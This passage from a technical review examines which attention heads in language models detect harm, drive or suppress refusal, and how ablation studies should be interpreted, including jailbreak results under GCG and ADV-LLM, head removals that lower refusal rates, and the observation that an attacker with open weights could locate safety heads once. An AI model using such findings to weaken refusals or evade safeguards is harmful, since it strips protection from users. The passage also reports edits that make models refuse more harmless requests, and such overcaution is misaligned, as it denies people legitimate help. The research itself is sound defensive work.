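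Studies of whole layers also support the separation of harm detection from refusal. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure appears in five model families. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* describes an early activation pattern associated with refusal that often persists when the GCG attack has suppressed the final refusal signal. An attack can therefore succeed without preventing the model from detecting harm.

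### What strengthening the heads achieves

If detection and refusal are separate steps, strengthening both should work better than strengthening one. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3% of heads of each kind. In another version, they also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The table shows the share of safe replies under ADV-LLM, as judged by Llama-Guard.

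| Model | Unmodified | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Both | Both, plus neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 37% | 54% | 89% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 79% | 57% | 92% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 26% | 16% | 48% | 68% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% | 17% | 26% | 41% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 4% | 4% | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 50% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

The prediction holds in five models. In Qwen3, also doubling the refusal heads undoes most of the gain from doubling the detection heads, and in Llama-3, adding the neurons reduces the share of safe replies from 89% to 27%. Scaling the heads too much can also make a model less safe. When both kinds of head were scaled by four instead of two, only 6% of Llama-2's replies under GCG were safe, compared with 55% for the unmodified model. Such strong scaling probably damages the model in general, since tripling the detection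 heads and doubling the refusal heads in Qwen3 lowered its MMLU score from 72.6 to 43.5.

The milder edits that Chu and colleagues recommend lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by an average of 1.7%. They also made five of the six models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Mistral's refusal rate on these rose from 32% to 48%, a larger increase than the paper's description of it as marginal suggests. Some of the added safety therefore comes from refusing suspicious-looking requests more often, whether or not they are harmful. The protection was weaker when the attacker optimised GCG against the edited model. Mistral then gave safe replies 62% of the time, up from 36% before the edit, and Guanaco 18%, up from 10%. The main experiments don't include doubling the same number of random heads, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on which heads are chosen.

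### Vision-language models that detect harm and answer anyway

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can put the harmful part of a request in the image. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs mostly innocent questions with harmful images. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, failed to refuse 87% of these requests, yet linear probes on more than half of its heads distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 80% accuracy.

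So many probes were accurate that accuracy alone couldn't single out a few important heads. Zheng and colleagues reduced the training data from 10% of the dataset to 0.1%, or about two examples, and repeated the procedure 20 times with different examples. A probe trained on two examples can succeed only if the difference between harmful and harmless requests stands out from everything else in the head's output. Most heads failed this test, and the researchers used the term "safety heads" for the few that consistently passed.

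Removing 32 of these safety heads lowered the refusal rate by 15%, while the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, hardly changed. (The paper sometimes describes the refusal rate as rising, which contradicts its abstract and argument.) Removing 32 random heads did more general damage, and the model began to give irrelevant answers. Removing 64 safety heads also reduced the MM-Vet score sharply, which suggests that the additional heads were not specific to safety.

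A second experiment used images with added noise meant to make the model comply, and it gave different results for the 64 heads.

| Safety heads removed | None | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

In this experiment, removing 32 heads had little effect on safety, while removing 64 had a large effect and slightly reduced general ability. In both experiments, Zheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so some successful attacks may not have produced anything harmful.

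Zheng and colleagues chose these heads for how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so in Chu and colleagues' terms they are closer to detection heads than to refusal heads. The ablations suggest that the model uses the heads' signal when it refuses, but the model's high failure rate shows that the signal often isn't enough to produce a refusal. To address this, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the safety heads' outputs and added an instruction to refuse whenever it flagged a request. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA from 87.2% to 3.6%, while the share of harmless requests that passed fell from 94.9% to 90.0%. A classifier trained on MM-SafetyBench was also 88.6% accurate on another set of images and questions, so it had learned more than the style of one benchmark.

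*AISA* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It takes a signal from 16 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model, detects harmful prompts about as well as GPT-5-mini, and uses the result to raise the scores of safe tokens at the start of the reply.

Zheng and colleagues also found fewer safety heads in LLaVA when it received images than when it received only text. They found more after additional safety training, which raised the refusal rate from 42% to 81%. They conclude that adding vision removes some of the model's "shields". This is plausible, but they compared only three versions of one model, and the safety training could also have strengthened the link to refusal.

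### Heads that work against refusal

A model may also fail to refuse because some heads counteract the refusal signal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for such heads in reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning, end it with a fixed series of tokens and then answer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones. They then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

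In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose during the reasoning, stabilized at about the same level as in safer models, and then fell abruptly at the final tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and led to more refusals.

They interpret the high score before the cliff as an intention to refuse. But all the refusals in the probe's training data answered harmful requests, and all the ordinary answers came from harmless chats, so the probe may partly detect a harmful subject. The high score could then mean that the model has detected harm during its reasoning, not necessarily that it is about to refuse. The absence of a cliff on harmless requests doesn't show which interpretation is right, because the score has to be high before it can fall.

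To trace the drop to particular heads, Yin and colleagues took what each head writes at the closing tokens and gave it to the probe as if no other head in the layer had written anything:

$$s_h = w \cdot \left(W_O^h z^h\right) + b$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's output before its output matrix $W_O^h$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. Since $b$ is the same for every head, the ranking depends on the dot product. If $w$ is (2, −1), a head that writes (1, 0) adds 2 to the score and a head that writes (−1, 1) subtracts 3. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions, and the researchers called them refusal suppression heads. Like direct logit contribution, the method ignores what later layers do with a head's output.

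Zeroing the most suppressive 3% of heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. That appears to mean 3% of all the model's heads, or about 31 in a model with 1,024. Before any changes, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 gave harmful answers to 32% of JailbreakBench requests, and the 7-billion-parameter version to 31%. Zeroing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't have the models write replies in that condition because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

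This is good evidence that the models can be made to refuse without further training. The evidence that these heads are specifically responsible is weaker, because the main experiments don't zero random heads for comparison. Ablation may also reduce harmful answers by making the models worse at answering anything, and the paper doesn't test the ablated models' general ability. Yin and colleagues warn that self-repair by the remaining components limits what ablation can achieve. They add that a head may serve several functions, so removing it could harm performance elsewhere.

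For practical use, they prefer to choose training examples by the size of the cliff. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in the larger model and from 31% to 3% in the smaller. Training on all the examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1%.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes a different kind of suppression, using questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B often refuses these questions when it can answer freely, but rarely when the prompt requires a single letter. When the researchers ablated the heads that raise the scores of the answer letters, a measure of the probability of refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers barely changed this measure. The effect was weaker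 in Qwen3-8B.

These heads may not act on refusal at all. Because probabilities add up to 1, a head that makes "B" more likely makes "I" (the start of "I cannot") less likely, even if it writes nothing along the refusal direction. Removing this competition restored only a small part of refusal, which remained at about 5%.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

A model should also decline some harmless questions, such as a request for the phone number of a character in a novel. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that heads involved in these knowledge refusals tend to be involved in safety refusals too. It also examines what the two kinds of refusal share, using 213 sets of four similar prompts: a question about something that doesn't exist, an unsafe request, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. The difference of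 means between the refused prompts and their counterparts gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals.

At the layer where they were most similar, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, or an angle of 37° to 46°. The researchers took the direction midway between them as the common component. They report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along it, but this follows from the angle and isn't separate evidence. The remaining parts of the two directions also lie along a single line, with knowledge refusals at one end and safety refusals at the other.

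A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The researchers infer that a model first selects refusal and later specifies the reason. They also translated the final-layer directions into words. The direction common to both kinds of refusal favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

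They looked for the heads involved in three models that they had fine-tuned first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. Ablating the five heads that wrote most strongly along the common direction weakened the common component more than ablating random heads did. Ablating the ten most knowledge-specific heads also weakened the knowledge component more than ablating random heads did. But the three models differed in where the heads were and what they affected.

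| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the top five common heads | Last fifth of the layers | Last fifth of the layers | Spread from 12% to 60% of the way through |
| Effect of ablating knowledge-specific heads | Mainly on knowledge refusals | Mainly on knowledge refusals | Also shifts safety refusals, in the opposite direction |
| Increase in refusals from steering along either direction | Largest | Moderate | Small |

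The ablations measured how far the activations pointed along each direction, not whether the model stopped refusing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested refusals directly by copying one head's output at the last token from a prompt that a Llama model answered to a similar prompt that it refused. The heads with the strongest effect were in the late layers, as were the common heads in the fine-tuned Llama. Each of the best three reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. A late head can evidently push the activations towards refusal without being able to change by itself whether the model refuses.

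## What removing a head can and cannot show

Ablating a head can understate its importance if other components compensate for the loss (self-repair), or overstate it if the replacement output is unlike what the head normally produces. The result also depends on which replacement the researcher uses.

### Zero or average

Suppose a head adds 2 units to the score of the right answer on one prompt and 1.5 units on the average prompt. Replacing its output with zeros removes all 2 units, while replacing it with its average output removes only 0.5, because the average still supplies 1.5. The 2 units are the head's whole contribution on this prompt, and the 0.5 is the part specific to this prompt. If a head raised the score of "I" at the start of every reply, it would look important when its output was replaced with zeros but irrelevant when it was replaced with the average.

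Now suppose a second head responds to the change and makes up 60% of the loss.

| Replacement | Contribution removed | Made up by the second head | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The same head now has four plausible measures of importance, from 0.2 to 2.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary, since nothing makes zero a neutral value. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions, which makes any remaining harm harder to attribute to the replacement.

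### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first described this kind of compensation in 2022, in OpenAI's small model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads called name movers help to write that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three heads reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 points to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution was supporting the answer.

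The discoverers suspected that dropout was the cause, because training with random parts switched off would reward spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in *The Hydra Effect* in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

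McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while the model recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text and found self-repair in several series of models. They measured it as the gap between the removed head's contribution and the actual drop in the score, which is 1.2 in the first row of the table above. The gap varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

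Rushing and Nanda found two partial explanations. The first is rescaling. Before computing the final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right answer's score is 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing that head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21, although no other component has taken over the head's function. They roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They advise against replacing a head's output with zeros because this can change the stream's size more than other replacements do.

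The second explanation is that neurons in later MLPs subtract part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 unit and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for the head's removal on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

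*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small research model. As the retrieval heads were removed, other heads backed them up by adding more to the answer, and heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression remained.

### Opposition already present in the intact model

The subtracting neurons suggest that some "repair" can happen without any reaction to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. It proposes that some components always push against an important signal and stop pushing when the signal is removed.

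Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They gradually changed these neurons and measured how much various later components contributed to the verdict.

To compare different replacements, they put them all on one scale. If $v$ is the replacement value, its dose is

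$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two paired statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$.

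| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Output on another true statement | 5 | +1 |
| Average over many statements | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Output on a false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Replacing a head's output with its average nearly removes the signal about whether a statement is true, as intended. Setting the output to zero moves it far past its value for a false statement, so any damage may come from a strong signal in the wrong direction. Using the output from another prompt either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which prompt the researcher draws.

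Replacing a head's output with its average isn't reliably neutral either. In GPT-2, doing this to each of two name-mover heads gave a typical dose of almost exactly zero, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. The formula divides by $\Delta$, so pairs on which the head's output barely differs get very large doses.

Within that range, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line:

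$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. A counterweight with $b = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 at a dose of zero. Its response to the signal is the same at every dose, but a researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that it had switched from hindering the answer to rescuing it.

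A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a true backup, because it gives only two points and a line fits any two points. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat and then rise, so Ahmad and colleagues also tested partial ablations. Lines fitted to the results at three ablation strengths predicted the results at two others to within 9% of the component's range in the median case. Of 81 components later in the model, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion may differ for other components.

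The same test worked for seven of ten later heads in GPT-2, including five of the known backups, and all seven were counterweights. A head already known for suppressing copying was by far the strongest. The figures from Gong and colleagues fit a gradual response fairly well, although they describe the backups as dormant. The backups contributed 0.57 points before any removal, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

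Most of the components in the main experiment were MLP neurons, and the task had a one-word answer. The responses also levelled off at doses beyond −1, a range that zeroing often reaches. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may switch on only after an ablation. They suggest that counterweights could explain why refusal partly recovers after an intervention, but haven't tested this. Differences in dose might also help explain the conflicting results of refusal ablations, since spreading a head's attention evenly and shrinking its output could move the refusal signal by very different amounts.

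The two accounts lead to different ways of finding the components that mask the effect of removing a head. Counterweights are already active before the removal, and the model's weights gave a fair indication of which would respond most strongly. To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues removed each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked candidates by how much more their removal mattered without the name movers. This separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, versus 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

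### Effects that no single head reproduces

Redundancy also varies between models. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures such as one of a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. For pictures where the intact model correctly answered "red", they removed the heads that activation patching had linked to this answer and counted how often the model switched to "blue".

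| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers changed by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers changed by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Of the answers changed by the group, share that no single head changed | 85.5% | 35.3% |

Testing heads one at a time would reveal an important head in PaliGemma but might miss the whole group in Qwen-VL 7B. Results can differ even between models from the same developer, since one head in the smaller Qwen-VL 3B changed 41.1% of answers.

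An answer changes only when a rival overtakes it, so the 85.5% doesn't measure self-repair. If "red" leads by 3 points and each of four heads supplies 1 point, removing any one of them leaves "red" ahead, while removing all four makes "blue" win. The heads could each contribute to the answer without compensating for one another. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, even where the answer stayed the same. Measuring the lead too would therefore reveal contributions that a count of changed answers misses.

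### Heads with several functions

Even an accurate measurement on one task doesn't show what else the head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at Anthropic built to examine heads over a broad range of text. They used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including some that earlier studies had named after a particular task.

One of these was a "line width" head, which helps to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. In general text, the model receives the year 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second piece to the first. It did the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct functions. The description "years" was also too broad,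 because in one test the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

Earlier work had studied an "answer selection" head on multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated the head most contained such a question. The head also seemed to help with classifying sentiment and continuing a dialogue, apparently by finding and copying content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one broad thing across these tasks, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test it.

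They understood a third head only in part. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the misplaced city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, many of its strongest responses didn't fit this pattern. It once attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which made sense only because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position.

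One label may therefore be enough to describe the answer selection head, but it isn't enough for the line width head. This matters for ablation because ablating a head removes everything it does. If a developer ablated the line width head to change how a model breaks lines, the model's handling of dates might change too. Since a head can perform different functions by writing in different directions, removing one direction could be more precise than removing the whole head.

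Several functions can also conflict, so removing a head can improve a model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models with about 3 billion parameters each for up to three heads whose removal would help with a given task. They chose the heads using one set of examples and tested their removal on another. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. SmolLM3 gained the most, rising from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic.

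Nguyen and colleagues also proved that training can produce such heads in a simplified attention model. When two tasks need the same input feature to have different effects, training can place the conflict in one head, and removing that head helps one task but harms the other. The researchers don't know whether this explains the gains in the real models. But if removing a head improves a behaviour, that doesn't show that the head is useless or that its main function is to suppress that behaviour.

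### Controls for a convincing claim

Wang and Veitch showed that comparison with random heads weakened the case for using edits to locate truthfulness. Ablations need the same comparison. Huang (2026) worked through this and several other checks on GPT-2 in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

The first problem was a programming error in existing code, which zeroed part of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads together, so it never removed an individual head. The corrected scores had almost no correlation with the faulty ones (0.057), and the two lists of top five heads shared no heads.

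Huang then used a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. To avoid choosing heads that scored well only by chance, Huang picked the five highest-scoring heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five.

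Matching random heads by layer is difficult for large groups. *Thought Anchors* (2025) paired its selected heads with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. A selection of 512 heads included most of the heads in some late layers, leaving too few others for a full match.

A test on an unrelated task changed Huang's conclusion. Removing the same five heads, one at a time, also lowered the log probability of correct answers to simple sums, by about 0.27 on average. The extra damage to copying was no greater than the extra damage from removing many random sets of heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). Three of the five heads were in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer. The five heads evidently matter for copying, but probably because much of the model's processing depends on them. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative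 of GPT-2, the chosen heads did affect copying more specifically.

Accuracy could not have shown the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 got every sum wrong even before any head was removed. It scored 99.5% on copying, so removing a head could have made it much less confident without changing many answers. Log probabilities can show both effects.

Huang used only zeros, so the effects might partly come from the unfamiliar replacement values. Repeating an ablation with averages is an easy way to check this, and sometimes the results agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

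In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), by contrast, replacing the outputs of heads linked to reasoning with their averages lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and doing the same to a comparison group lowered it by about as much. The researchers used zeros instead for their main tests, so they treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when nothing replaces their output. They don't treat the size of the drop as a measure of how much the heads normally contribute.

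## Whether fine-tuned models keep the heads of their base model

Finding the heads behind one behaviour can take hours of computing, and developers keep releasing new fine-tuned versions of popular models. If the same heads are behind that behaviour in the fine-tuned versions, a developer could search the base model once and use the result for all of them. An attacker with the weights of an open base model could do the same.

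A base model and the models fine-tuned from it form a lineage, which several papers call a family. Researchers have found that models in a lineage have largely the same truthful, retrieval and safety heads. This overlap may not reflect anything specific to truthfulness, retrieval or safety, because fine-tuning changes attention weights very little.

### Scoring heads on whether an answer fits its context

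Choi and colleagues studied language models that developers had extended to accept images. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are built on Vicuna-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-Omni are built on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers gave each model a context, a question and an answer. They trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer to distinguish answers that fit the context from answers that don't. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits of the data.

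In one example, the context places a mountain in the Lake District National Park, and the answer places it in the Yorkshire Dales. This counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the context, so the score reflects faithfulness to the context more than truth about the world. The score may also reflect style. The Yorkshire Dales answer is a full sentence, while the paper's example of a correct answer is just a name, "Isla Fisher". If this difference is common in the dataset, a probe could do well by detecting length.

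The Truth Scores of base models and their multimodal descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 when both processed the same dataset (1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). In some tests, the descendant received the same text as its base model, with or without a plain black picture. In others, it received a real image where the base model received a description.

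A harder test used text for Vicuna and a separate set of questions about images for the LLaVA models. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64, but Vicuna's correlation with Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was only 0.04 to 0.08. The low Mistral correlation helps rule out the possibility that the scores depend only on depth, with poor probes in the early layers and good ones in the middle. In that case, Vicuna and Mistral should have correlated too, since both have 32 layers of 32 heads.

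Some of the drop from the first range to the second may come from the change of dataset rather than fine-tuning. Scoring Vicuna's heads on two datasets and correlating the two sets of scores would show how much. If that correlation were only 0.65, then 0.51 to 0.64 would be about as high as the correlation for any descendant could be.

These scores may not measure individual heads. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers took the activations after the attention block's output matrix and then cut each vector into head-sized pieces. That matrix mixes all the heads in the layer, so each piece would contain something from every head. If the code works this way, the correlations show that fine-tuning preserves slices of a layer's output, which is a weaker claim than that it preserves individual heads.

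### Adjusting a descendant with its base model's scores

Choi and colleagues then used the scores to change the models' behaviour. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by a gate:

$$g^h = 1 + \lambda\,(S^h - \bar S)$$

where $S^h$ is the head's Truth Score, $\bar S$ is the average score in its layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the average is 0.60 and $\lambda$ is 6. A head that scores 0.70 gets a gate of 1.6, and a head that scores 0.50 gets a gate of 0.4. No training is involved beyond the probes, and scores from the base model save work. Probing LLaVA-NeXT took about 22 times as much computation as probing Vicuna.

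The table shows the results of adjusting four multimodal models with the scores of their base models. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. The last column is the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the picture.

| Model | POPE accuracy, before → after | Captions with an invented object, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% → 86.7% | 23.0% → 17.4% |
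| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% → 88.3% | 13.4% → 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6% → 88.1% | 13.2% → 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1% → 87.3% | 11.4% → 10.8% |

On POPE, the changes were small. All four models found more of the objects that were present, but LLaVA-1.5 became slightly less accurate overall, so it must also have answered "yes" more often when the object was absent. The captions improved more, although a model can also lower its share of bad captions by mentioning fewer objects. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct is doubtful, since an appendix table for the same model and method gives 13.0% before and 13.2% after. In Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, the share of object mentions that were invented rose from 5.3% to 5.9%.

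The researchers also adjusted a text model, Vicuna, with the scores of its own base model, Llama-2-7B. Vicuna's accuracy at telling factual answers from hallucinated ones rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve. It identified 69% of the positive cases, up from 9%, but only 49% of its positive verdicts were correct, so the adjustment may mostly have made it give that verdict more often. With Vicuna's own scores, its accuracy was 38.5%. Choi and colleagues take the success of the base model's scores as further evidence of inheritance, but they used a strength of 6 for those scores and 4.5 for Vicuna's own.

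As a control, they replaced the term added to 1 with a random number between −1 and 1, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 86.9% to 86.1%. This is a much rougher intervention than TruthProbe's own. The random gates lie between 0 and 2, while TruthProbe's lie between 1 and 1.2, because for POPE it rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and uses a $\lambda$ of 0.2 for this model. Shuffling the real scores among the heads would be a fairer control, and using Mistral's scores on LLaVA would test directly whether descent matters.

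Some evidence suggests that high-scoring heads function similarly in a descendant model. Choi and colleagues examined where Vicuna's three highest-scoring heads attend in LLaVA-1.5. These heads attended to the part of the picture that the question was about, while the three lowest-scoring heads attended in stripes that hardly changed with the question. However, the low-scoring heads were mostly in early layers, so the difference may be due to layer depth rather than score.

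### Rotating one model's probes to fit another's

The near-zero correlation between Vicuna and Mistral could mean that they have no similar heads, or that they express similar information in different directions. To test the second possibility, Choi and colleagues looked for a rotation that would bring Vicuna's probes into line with Mistral's. They put the probes into two tables, $X_A$ for Vicuna and $X_B$ for Mistral, with one row of numbers per head. They centred the rows, scaled each to length 1 and computed

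$$X_A^{\top} X_B = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = U V^{\top}$$

where the first equation is a singular value decomposition and $R$ is the rotation that fits best. In two dimensions, if Vicuna's probes were (1, 0) and (0, 1) and Mistral's were (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a quarter turn would match them perfectly.

The researchers then used Vicuna's rotated probes to classify Mistral's activations, and compared the scores with Mistral's own. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They concluded that the two models partly share this information and that the low correlation is largely due to misalignment.

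"Largely" is too strong, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in Mistral's scores. The fit also uses Mistral's probes, and a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable numbers, so some improvement might appear even between models with nothing in common. Repeating the fit after shuffling Vicuna's heads would show how much improvement to expect by chance. But the method could also miss similar heads in different positions, because it pairs heads by position and their numbering is arbitrary in separately trained models.

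### Retrieval heads after further training

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern two years earlier when they scored heads on copying from the prompt. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between separately pretrained models. The variants included Llama-2-7B after further training on long texts, the chat version of Qwen1.5-14B, and Mixtral, which the researchers presume its developer made from Mistral-7B by replacing each MLP with eight.

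They also list Llama-2-13B as a variant of Llama-2-7B. The 13B model was trained separately and has more layers and heads, so it can't have inherited heads from the 7B model, and the correlation doesn't apply to it.

Most heads have a copying score at or near zero, so the few strong ones largely determine these correlations. This is useful here because removing those strong heads damages retrieval. Both groups of models already had retrieval heads before the extra training, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from large-scale pretraining and that later training makes only minor changes.

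Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, tested whether heads survive fine-tuning under harder conditions, by training only the attention weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct several times to handle texts of 32,000 tokens, starting from the original model each time and using different training data. For questions that require three linked facts, the model trained on real data had 129 heads that copied at least occasionally. The model trained on realistic synthetic data had 112, and the one trained on symbols and lookup tables had 74. About 80% of the heads in each of the smaller sets were also in the largest.

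Further training left the heads largely the same, but it changed how many of them copied and how well the shared ones worked. Zhao and colleagues took a model trained on symbolic data and replaced the activations of its shared heads with those from the model trained on real data. Its score on questions with a single relevant paragraph rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Doing the same with random heads gave 0.50, and with heads that copied only in the model trained on real data, it gave 0.43. In other combinations, replacing the activations of shared heads helped less, and in one it lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.19.

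### Safety heads and the exchange of attention weights

Zhou and colleagues compared the ten highest-ranked safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, both fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. The lists overlapped substantially, whichever of two alterations the researchers used to find the heads. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the test only compares the fine-tuned models with each other, so it doesn't show what those heads do in the base model, which has had no safety training.

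Zhou and colleagues took an aligned model, replaced all its attention weights with those of its base model, and kept everything else. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

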